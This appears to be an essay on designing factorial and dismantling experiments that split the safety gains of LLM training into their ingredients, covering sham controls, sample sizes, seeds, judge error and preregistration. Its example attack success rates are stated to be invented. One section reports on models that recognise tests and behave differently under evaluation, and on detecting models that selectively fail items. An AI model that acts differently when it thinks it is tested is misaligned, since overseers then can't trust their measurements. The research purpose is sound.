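A study could divide a safety gain between common and specific factors if it started every arm from the same checkpoint, included a sham control, tested every combination of the ingredients and repeated the runs enough times to measure small differences. None of the experiments described so far did all of this. For a small model, the training would take little compute. The hard part is deciding what to hold equal between the arms and measuring differences of a few points reliably.

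### Six arms from one checkpoint

Suppose researchers want to know the separate effects of adding written principles and contrast with rejected answers to SFT on safety examples. They copy one base checkpoint and treat the copies in six ways. The attack success rates below are invented, and the later calculations use them.

| Arm | Training | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | 60% |
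| Sham | The same amount of SFT, on harmless requests | 58% |
| Plain SFT | Safety requests with good answers | 20% |
| Contrast | Plain SFT plus a loss term against rejected answers | 14% |
| Principles | SFT on answers redrafted to fit a constitution | 16% |
| Both | Redrafted answers plus the contrast term | 12% |

The last four arms form a factorial design, which tests every combination of ingredients being present or absent. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) explains that changing one component at a time can't reveal when two components help only in combination. However, each new ingredient doubles the number of arms in a factorial design, so five ingredients need 32. That study tested four components in only eight of the sixteen possible combinations, chosen so that each component's average effect can be separated from interactions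 between two others. With this smaller design, some of the interactions can't be separated from each other.

Each ingredient also has to be added without changing anything else. ORPO becomes plain SFT when its contrast term has zero weight, so the arms with contrast can use ORPO's loss on the same preferred answers that their counterparts use for plain SFT. A single teacher model should write all the answers, then redraft them using a constitution for the principles arms and a style guide of the same length for the other arms.

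*Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) defines the effect of a training component as an average over random seeds, with every other part of the recipe held fixed. For an ingredient *k* and a seed *s*, the gain in attack success rate *m* is

$$\tau_k=\mathbb{E}_s\big[m(\text{without }k,\,s)-m(\text{with }k,\,s)\big]$$

### Choosing the sham

A sham arm should include whatever comes with any further training, such as the chat format, the teacher's style and the updates to the weights. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) built a control of this kind in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, which studies how harmless fine-tuning erodes safety. They trained a small Llama chat model on two sets of harmless questions, once with answers written by people and once with the model's own answers. Training on the human answers made the model much more willing to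 fulfil harmful requests, while training on its own answers had a far smaller effect. Most of the damage therefore came from the content or format of the human answers, not from the mechanics of fine-tuning.

The choice of sham can therefore change the attribution. Suppose harmless chat data had raised attack success in the sham arm to 70%. Sham training would then have contributed −10 points and safety SFT 50, even though the safety SFT was the same. For a model that can already chat, its own answers are the more neutral sham. A base model's own answers wouldn't teach it the chat format, so harmless answers from the teacher are a better sham for a base model.

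Researchers can also create a sham version of a single ingredient. If they swap the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs, the contrast term still adds computation but carries no information about safety. The style guide serves as the sham version of the constitution.

### Equal data, equal compute or equal distance

The arms should have the same prompts, training tokens, teacher and tuning effort, but these can't all be matched at once. The contrast arms process two answers per prompt, so on the same prompts they use about twice as much computation as plain SFT.

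Matching the training conditions on data shows which component improves safety most with a fixed set of prompts, while matching them on compute shows which one a developer with a fixed budget should choose. When compute is matched, plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT) would get extra prompts or a second pass over the data, which might close some of the gap between it and the methods that use more compute per prompt.

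Matching arms on KL divergence from the reference model shows whether an ingredient moves the model in a better direction or only moves it further. Suppose attack success is 14% in the contrast arm and 20% in the plain SFT arm, and that the latter falls to 15% when researchers train plain SFT for longer, until its divergence equals that of the contrast arm. Contrast then lowers attack success by 6 points at equal data and by 1 point at equal divergence. Both figures are correct, but divergence is itself a result of training, so matching on it removes any benefit that contrast brings by moving the model further. Matching therefore works better as a second analysis than as the main one, and researchers can do it without new runs if they save checkpoints during training.

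Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that researchers should choose training settings by performance on the task the model is being fine-tuned for, because otherwise the settings are arbitrary. When they fine-tuned models on harmless tasks, the models' harmfulness usually rose during the first two passes over the data and fell later, so the stopping point alone could change the conclusion. In safety training, the equivalent criterion would be a level of general ability that every arm has to keep.

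### One outcome and a limit on refusals

Before the first run, the researchers should name one primary outcome, including the attacks, the judge and the number of attempts per request. The number of attempts matters more than it may seem. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a published comparison in which one attack had 392 chances per request and its rival had one. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* attempts succeeds with probability

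$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With *p* at 1% and *K* at 392, this is 98%. The reported success rates were 89% for the first attack and 31% for the second, but those numbers don't show which attack is better.

The outcome also needs a limit on over-refusal. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested 192 models on eight benchmarks. Models that scored well on the harmful requests in HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to score badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). A study could require, for example, that no arm refuses more than 5% of a fixed set of harmless prompts. Without such a limit, the arm that refuses most is likely to score best, as the rejected methods in the automated searches did on HarmBench.

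Scoring a trivial strategy is also useful. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that a rule that labels everything unsafe scored higher than five of the models tested on R-Judge, a benchmark in which models assess records of agents' behaviour.

### Dividing the 48 points

In the invented example, the full package lowers attack success by 48 percentage points, from 60% to 12%. Sham training accounts for 2 of those points, moving from sham training to plain SFT accounts for 38, and the two specific ingredients together account for the other 8.

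The 8 points are harder to divide because principles and contrast each add less when the other is already present. Adding principles to plain SFT gains 4 points (from 20% to 16%), while removing them from the full package loses only 2 (from 12% to 14%). An additive study would therefore show twice the effect of principles that a dismantling study would, even if both were done correctly. Contrast likewise gains 6 points by itself and 4 when added to principles.

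A Shapley share, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, settles this by averaging over every order in which someone could add the ingredients. For a set *N* of *n* ingredients, where *v(S)* is the gain from the subset *S*, the share of ingredient *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Two ingredients can be added in only two orders, so principles get (4 + 2)/2 = 3 points and contrast gets (6 + 4)/2 = 5, which add up to 8. In a two-by-two design, these shares equal the main effects that a standard analysis reports. They divide credit fairly but are a poor guide to what to add next, because a developer who already uses contrast should expect 2 points from adding principles, not 3.

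SFT is credited with all 38 points because it came first in every arm, so the figure is not a Shapley share. If contrast without SFT on safety examples could also have taken the model from 58% to 25%, much of that credit would be open to dispute. Testing this would require extra arms. The 38 points also combine several common factors, including the safety prompts, the good answers and whatever the base model could already do.

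The split also depends on the scale. A log scale measures proportional reductions, so a fall from 20% to 10% counts as much as one from 60% to 30%.

| Source of the gain | Change | Share in points | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sham training | 60% to 58% | 4% | 2% |
| Shared SFT | 58% to 20% | 79% | 66% |
| Specific ingredients | 20% to 12% | 17% | 32% |

Points are more useful for readers who want to know how many harmful answers the training prevents in total, while the log scale is more useful for those who care about the failures that remain. The specific ingredients remove 40% of the attacks that still work after plain SFT. Most of the gain is shared on both scales here, but the specific share is nearly twice as large on the log scale.

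Whether two ingredients interact depends on the scale used to measure their effects. *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, measures an interaction as a difference of differences and notes that the result applies only to the chosen metric. If the two ingredients here didn't interact in percentage points, together they would lower the attack success rate by 6 + 4 = 10 points, but they lower it by 8. In proportional terms, contrast leaves 70% of successful attacks and principles leave 80%, so without an interaction the combined rate would be 20% × 0.7 × 0.8 = 11.2%. The observed rate is 12%, so on this scale the overlap between the ingredients almost disappears.

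### How many prompts

Telling 14% from 12% takes far more prompts than most benchmarks contain. For two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, a 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of independent prompts per arm is

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.84\times 0.226}{0.02^2}\approx 4{,}430$$

SORRY-Bench has 440 basic prompts, enough to reliably detect a drop of about 7 points from plain SFT's 20%. So 440 prompts are slightly too few to reliably detect even the 6-point effect of contrast.

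Giving both arms the same prompts reduces the number needed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each question, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. If the two arms' results correlate at 0.5, about 2,200 prompts are enough.

Related prompts have the opposite effect. Safety benchmarks often include many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Miller found that allowing for groups of related questions made the standard error on one reading test three times larger. With *m* versions of each request and a correlation ρ between them, the effective number of prompts is the actual number divided by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. If the 4,430 prompts were 443 requests in ten versions each, with ρ = 0.5, they would count as only about 800 independent prompts. *Code-Anchored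 Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), which repeated each coding task 13 times, found design effects between 2.4 and 12.4. Adding new requests therefore improves precision much more than adding new versions of old ones.

### How many training runs

No number of prompts can make up for having too few training runs. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning agents in a grid world, separates the sources of error. Applied to language models, with *S* seeds, *M* prompts and *R* answers per prompt, the variance of an arm's average score is

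$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{S}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{M}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}\times\text{prompt}}}{SM}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{SMR}$$

Only more seeds reduce the first term. If the standard deviation between seeds is 2 points, two runs of identical training will differ by more than 2 points about half the time, even with unlimited prompts. Detecting a true difference of 2 points between two arms then takes about 2 × 7.84 × (2/2)² ≈ 16 runs per arm.

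The factorial design lets researchers test both main effects with the number of runs an ordinary comparison would need for one. With 8 runs in each of the four cells, 16 include contrast and 16 do not, and the same 32 runs also divide equally between principles and no principles. Eight sham runs bring the total to 40 for each base model. Interactions take more runs to detect. An interaction of 2 points, like the one in the example, would need about 32 runs per cell, or 128 in all.

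The assumed spread of 2 points may be too low. Fraser and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run with five seeds. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. A range of 9 points among five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 4, which would raise the requirement from 16 runs per arm to 63. This estimate comes from their most extreme case and includes some randomness in how the model chose its words, so only a pilot can safely establish the spread for a particular recipe.

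Researchers should also choose the seeds in advance. The grid-world study fixed its 30 seeds before any run started and used the same ones for both architectures it compared. This made it harder to drop an unlucky run without anyone noticing.

Researchers would also have to repeat the 40 runs on several base models before generalising to others.

### When is a small difference no difference?

An equivalence test checks whether the difference between two arms is smaller than a margin Δ in either direction. It combines two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the difference is Δ or more and one of the hypothesis that it is −Δ or less. If both hypotheses are rejected, the arms are equivalent within the margin. At the 5% level, this happens when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and Δ.

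*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is one of the few safety evaluations to test for equivalence. It tested whether scaffolds, the software that turns a model into an agent, change six models' scores on four safety benchmarks, using an equivalence margin of 2 points fixed in advance. One scaffold lowered safety by 0.8 points. With 60,112 scored answers, this drop was statistically significant, but the scaffold was still equivalent to no scaffold within the margin. Another scaffold lowered safety by 7.3 points and was not equivalent. Reporting only significance would have put both in the same category.

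However, a change can have a small effect and still meet the criterion for equivalence. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), a robotics study, changed one part of a system at a time. Five variants each performed one to three points worse, and all five were equivalent to the original within the study's margin. For two of them the interval still excluded zero, so the study describes their effect as "no more than a few points, in a consistent direction". Several small losses could add up to a large one if a developer removed all the parts at once.

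Showing that two methods are equivalent takes at least as many runs as finding a difference between them. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds, and methods count as equivalent if they differ by less than 2 points. Showing equivalence then takes about 18 runs per arm if the true difference is zero and about 50 if it is 1 point. Most comparisons of safety methods have far fewer, so a tie usually means that there were too few runs to tell whether the methods are equivalent.

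Choosing the margin means judging how large a difference matters. In the example, 2 points are only 4% of the total gain, but they equal a sixth of the attacks that still succeed against the full package. Someone who expects most of the gain to be shared could make that conclusion almost certain by choosing a wide margin, which is a good reason to fix the margin before seeing any results.

### Under-tuned baselines

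Uneven tuning can bias comparisons of safety training methods, much as researcher allegiance can bias therapy trials. Suppose researchers try 20 settings for their own method and one for its rival, all the settings are equally good, and chance varies the scores with a standard deviation of 2 points. By luck alone, the best of the 20 will look about 3.7 points better than average, which is more than the main effect of principles in the example.

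Researchers should give every arm the same number of tuning trials over equally wide ranges, then retrain each arm's best setting with new seeds and score it on new prompts. Retesting removes the luck but not the advantage of having searched harder, so equal tuning is also necessary. A stricter version would let supporters of each method tune it themselves. Claimed advantages have already disappeared under equal tuning in matched comparisons of DPO's variants.

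Current practice falls well short of this. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the experiments behind SaLoRA and SafeLoRA, two widely cited methods for keeping a model safe during fine-tuning. The two sets differed in the layers trained, the learning rate, the number of passes through the training data, the harmful questions asked and the judge used to score the answers, so the published figures can't show which method works better.

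### Saturated benchmarks

A prompt that every arm refuses carries no information about the difference between them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use item response theory, a method from educational testing, to measure how informative each prompt is. The probability that a model with ability θ passes item *j* is

$$P_j(\theta)=\sigma\big(a_j(\theta-b_j)\big), \qquad I_j(\theta)=a_j^2\,P_j(\theta)\big(1-P_j(\theta)\big)$$

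where $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, $a_j$ is how sharply it separates stronger from weaker models, and $I_j$ is its information. Other things being equal, an item that a model passes 95% of the time provides about a fifth as much information as one it passes half the time.

A dismantling study should use a pilot to choose attacks that succeed more often. Attack success rates of 14% and 12% correspond to an odds ratio of about 1.2. If the same ratio held on prompts where about half the attacks succeed, the gap would be 4.4 points, and detecting it would take about 2,000 independent prompts per arm instead of 4,430. The pilot should use models outside the final comparison, because choosing prompts on which the final arms happen to differ would exaggerate the difference.

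The same methods can shorten benchmarks. About ten well-chosen items gave a more accurate estimate of a model's full score on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or OR-Bench-Hard than ten random ones. A ten-item test is useful for checking many checkpoints during tuning, but it is much too coarse to detect a 2-point effect.

### Judges that err differently on different arms

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, combined the prompts of five benchmarks with the scoring methods of all five and tested 13 open models. Changing the scoring method moved a model's unsafe rate more (median standard deviation 15.5 points) than changing the prompts (9.9 points). They call this suggestive, since it held for only 8 of the 13 models. One benchmark's scoring method rated 97% of answers to that benchmark's prompts unsafe, while another's rated about 12% of the same answers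 unsafe.

The models whose rank depended most on the choice of benchmark were fine-tuned for particular fields. One finance model's rank moved across nine of the 13 places. This is a problem for a dismantling study, because its trained arms are all fine-tuned from one model and have similar scores.

A judge that errs equally on every arm shrinks the differences between them, while one that errs unequally can create differences. Chouldechova and colleagues show this with a short formula. If α is the true attack success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, the expected measured rate is

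$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In their example, two systems both give harmful answers half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge flags 76% of harmful answers and 16% of harmless ones from the first system, but 90% and 30% from the second. Overall accuracy therefore isn't enough to validate a judge.

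Much smaller errors would matter in the invented study. Suppose two arms both truly give harmful answers 12% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of those answers from each. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers from one arm and 5% from the other, the measured rates are 12.6% and 15.2%. That gap is larger than the one between the contrast arm and the full package.

Training can easily produce such an imbalance, because it changes how a model writes. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that a judge missed up to 24 percentage points more of the harmful answers when only their style was changed. Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw the opposite error. After training on multiple-choice questions, some models answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the classifier Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe.

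*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels on answers to attacks. On a balanced subset, the judges did little better than chance, and averaging their scores didn't help. But people labelled only answers that another judge had flagged as harmful, which left out all the plain refusals, so the result applies to difficult cases, not to a typical test set. Those cases still matter in a dismantling study, because two good methods may differ mostly on borderline answers.

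Human labels from every arm are the best remedy. With them, researchers can estimate both error rates for each arm and solve the formula for the true rate:

$$\alpha=\frac{\text{measured rate}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

Estimating a false-positive rate of 3% to within 1 point takes about 1,100 labelled harmless answers per arm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, which multiplies the attack success rate by the share of flagged answers that are actually harmful. This correction removes false alarms but can't add back the harmful answers that the judge missed.

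Blinding the judge to which arm produced each answer also helps. Gringras removed traces of the scaffold from answers before a judge model scored them, and researchers could likewise remove visible reasoning or formatting that reveals the arm. In the same study, replacing the judge model with a search for refusal keywords would have changed four of five exploratory findings and reversed some of them.

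### Models that recognise tests

If one ingredient of safety training makes a model better at recognising tests, its measured effect may partly disappear in ordinary use. Training a model to reason about rules could plausibly make it better at recognising tests.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* and found that 24 could tell tests from ordinary use better than chance. The best scored 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Presenting requests as hypothetical lowered firm refusals by 5.8 points. On HarmBench, one change of framing raised compliance by 30 points, but only 21 of the 140 framing effects were significant. A model may treat a hypothetical request as less harmful, so test recognition didn't necessarily cause these changes.

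A dismantling study can check for this bias by giving every arm matched prompts with and without signs of a test. If the gap between the arms is the same on both kinds of prompt, test recognition probably doesn't explain it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues offer another check, which flags models that fail easy items while passing hard ones. It detected at least 80% of models instructed to behave more cautiously on only some items, with a false-alarm rate of 10%, but only 35% of those instructed to do so on every item. Models that learned such behaviour in training might be harder to detect.

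### Selective reporting

Researchers who run many analyses and publish the best one can find an effect in almost any data. Vaccaro simulated this in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) with an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence an estimate. Across 2,430 reasonable combinations of model, prompt and analysis, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative.

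Publishing only significant results also exaggerates real effects. Suppose an ingredient truly adds 2 points, the spread between seeds is 2 points, and each study has two runs per arm. The average published gain will then be about 5 points. Psychologists have seen a similar pattern. Vaccaro cites a replication project in which 97% of the original results were significant but only 36% of the replications were, and the replications' effects were about half as large.

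The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, arms, seeds, margin and analysis before collecting data, then report every arm. Vaccaro's template also includes the history of pilot tests, because trying 15 prompts and registering the best one is another form of selection. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI research venues don't require preregistration, and Gringras calls it "virtually non-existent" in safety evaluation.

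Researchers can still change a registered plan if they disclose the change. Gringras found that the registered sycophancy questions actually tested factual knowledge, added a new set in an addendum, and kept the old questions as a control. The study's log of such changes lets readers judge them.

The plan should also limit the number of tests. Six arms allow 15 pairwise comparisons, so at least one false positive is quite likely. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for all pairs, not just those a user reports. It would be better still to name the two main effects as the primary tests and treat everything else as exploratory.

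### Pooling results from different papers

Few groups can afford hundreds of runs. They could instead combine published comparisons, as psychotherapy researchers did, but only if the papers measured the same thing. Pooling attack success rates requires the same kind of attack, the same number of attempts and comparable judges. It also requires the same comparator, but "SFT" may mean training on safety examples in one paper and on general instructions in another.

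A dismantling study may have to report results separately for each kind of harm. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study, the benchmarks ranked models similarly on concrete harms such as fraud, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate. Gringras estimated the reliability of a safety score averaged over four benchmarks at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the interval, from 0 to 0.88, is too wide to show whether such an average is meaningful.

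Even papers that agree on their measures would have to publish more than averages. They would need to report at least the result for every prompt and seed, the tuning budget for each arm, the size of the dataset and any failed runs. With the individual answers, someone could rescore all the papers using one judge. Chouldechova and colleagues found that existing logs often weren't detailed enough to correct such problems afterwards, so they had to run new experiments.

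### Where ablation itself misleads

A well-run ablation can still mislead when ingredients are redundant. Suppose two ingredients each lower attack success from 20% to 12%, and using both also gives 12%. Removing either one from the full package leaves attack success at 12%, so both would look useless in a dismantling study. Removing both raises it to 20%, and each one's Shapley share of that 8-point difference is 4 points. A company that dropped both ingredients because of the two null results would lose the entire specific gain. A factorial design reveals the redundancy because it includes an arm with neither ingredient.

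Ablations can also overstate a component's importance. If researchers tune the full package and then remove one part without retuning the rest, some of the drop in performance may come from settings that no longer fit. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) adds that a clean ablation measures a component's contribution on one benchmark but doesn't establish that the component would help elsewhere or that the components are independent.

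Small models make the study affordable, but their results may not hold for large ones. In constitutional training, for example, skipping the critique hurt only small models, while a single general principle worked well only with a very large preference model. Researchers therefore can't assume whether an ingredient will matter more or less as models get larger.

Running the same design at three or four model sizes would show whether an effect grows or shrinks as models get larger. The researchers could then publish a prediction for a much larger model and test it with one run in each of the four cells. If the spread between seeds were still 2 points, those four runs would estimate each main effect to within about 4 points. That is precise enough to detect that a 10-point effect had disappeared, but not to confirm the 3-point effect of principles.
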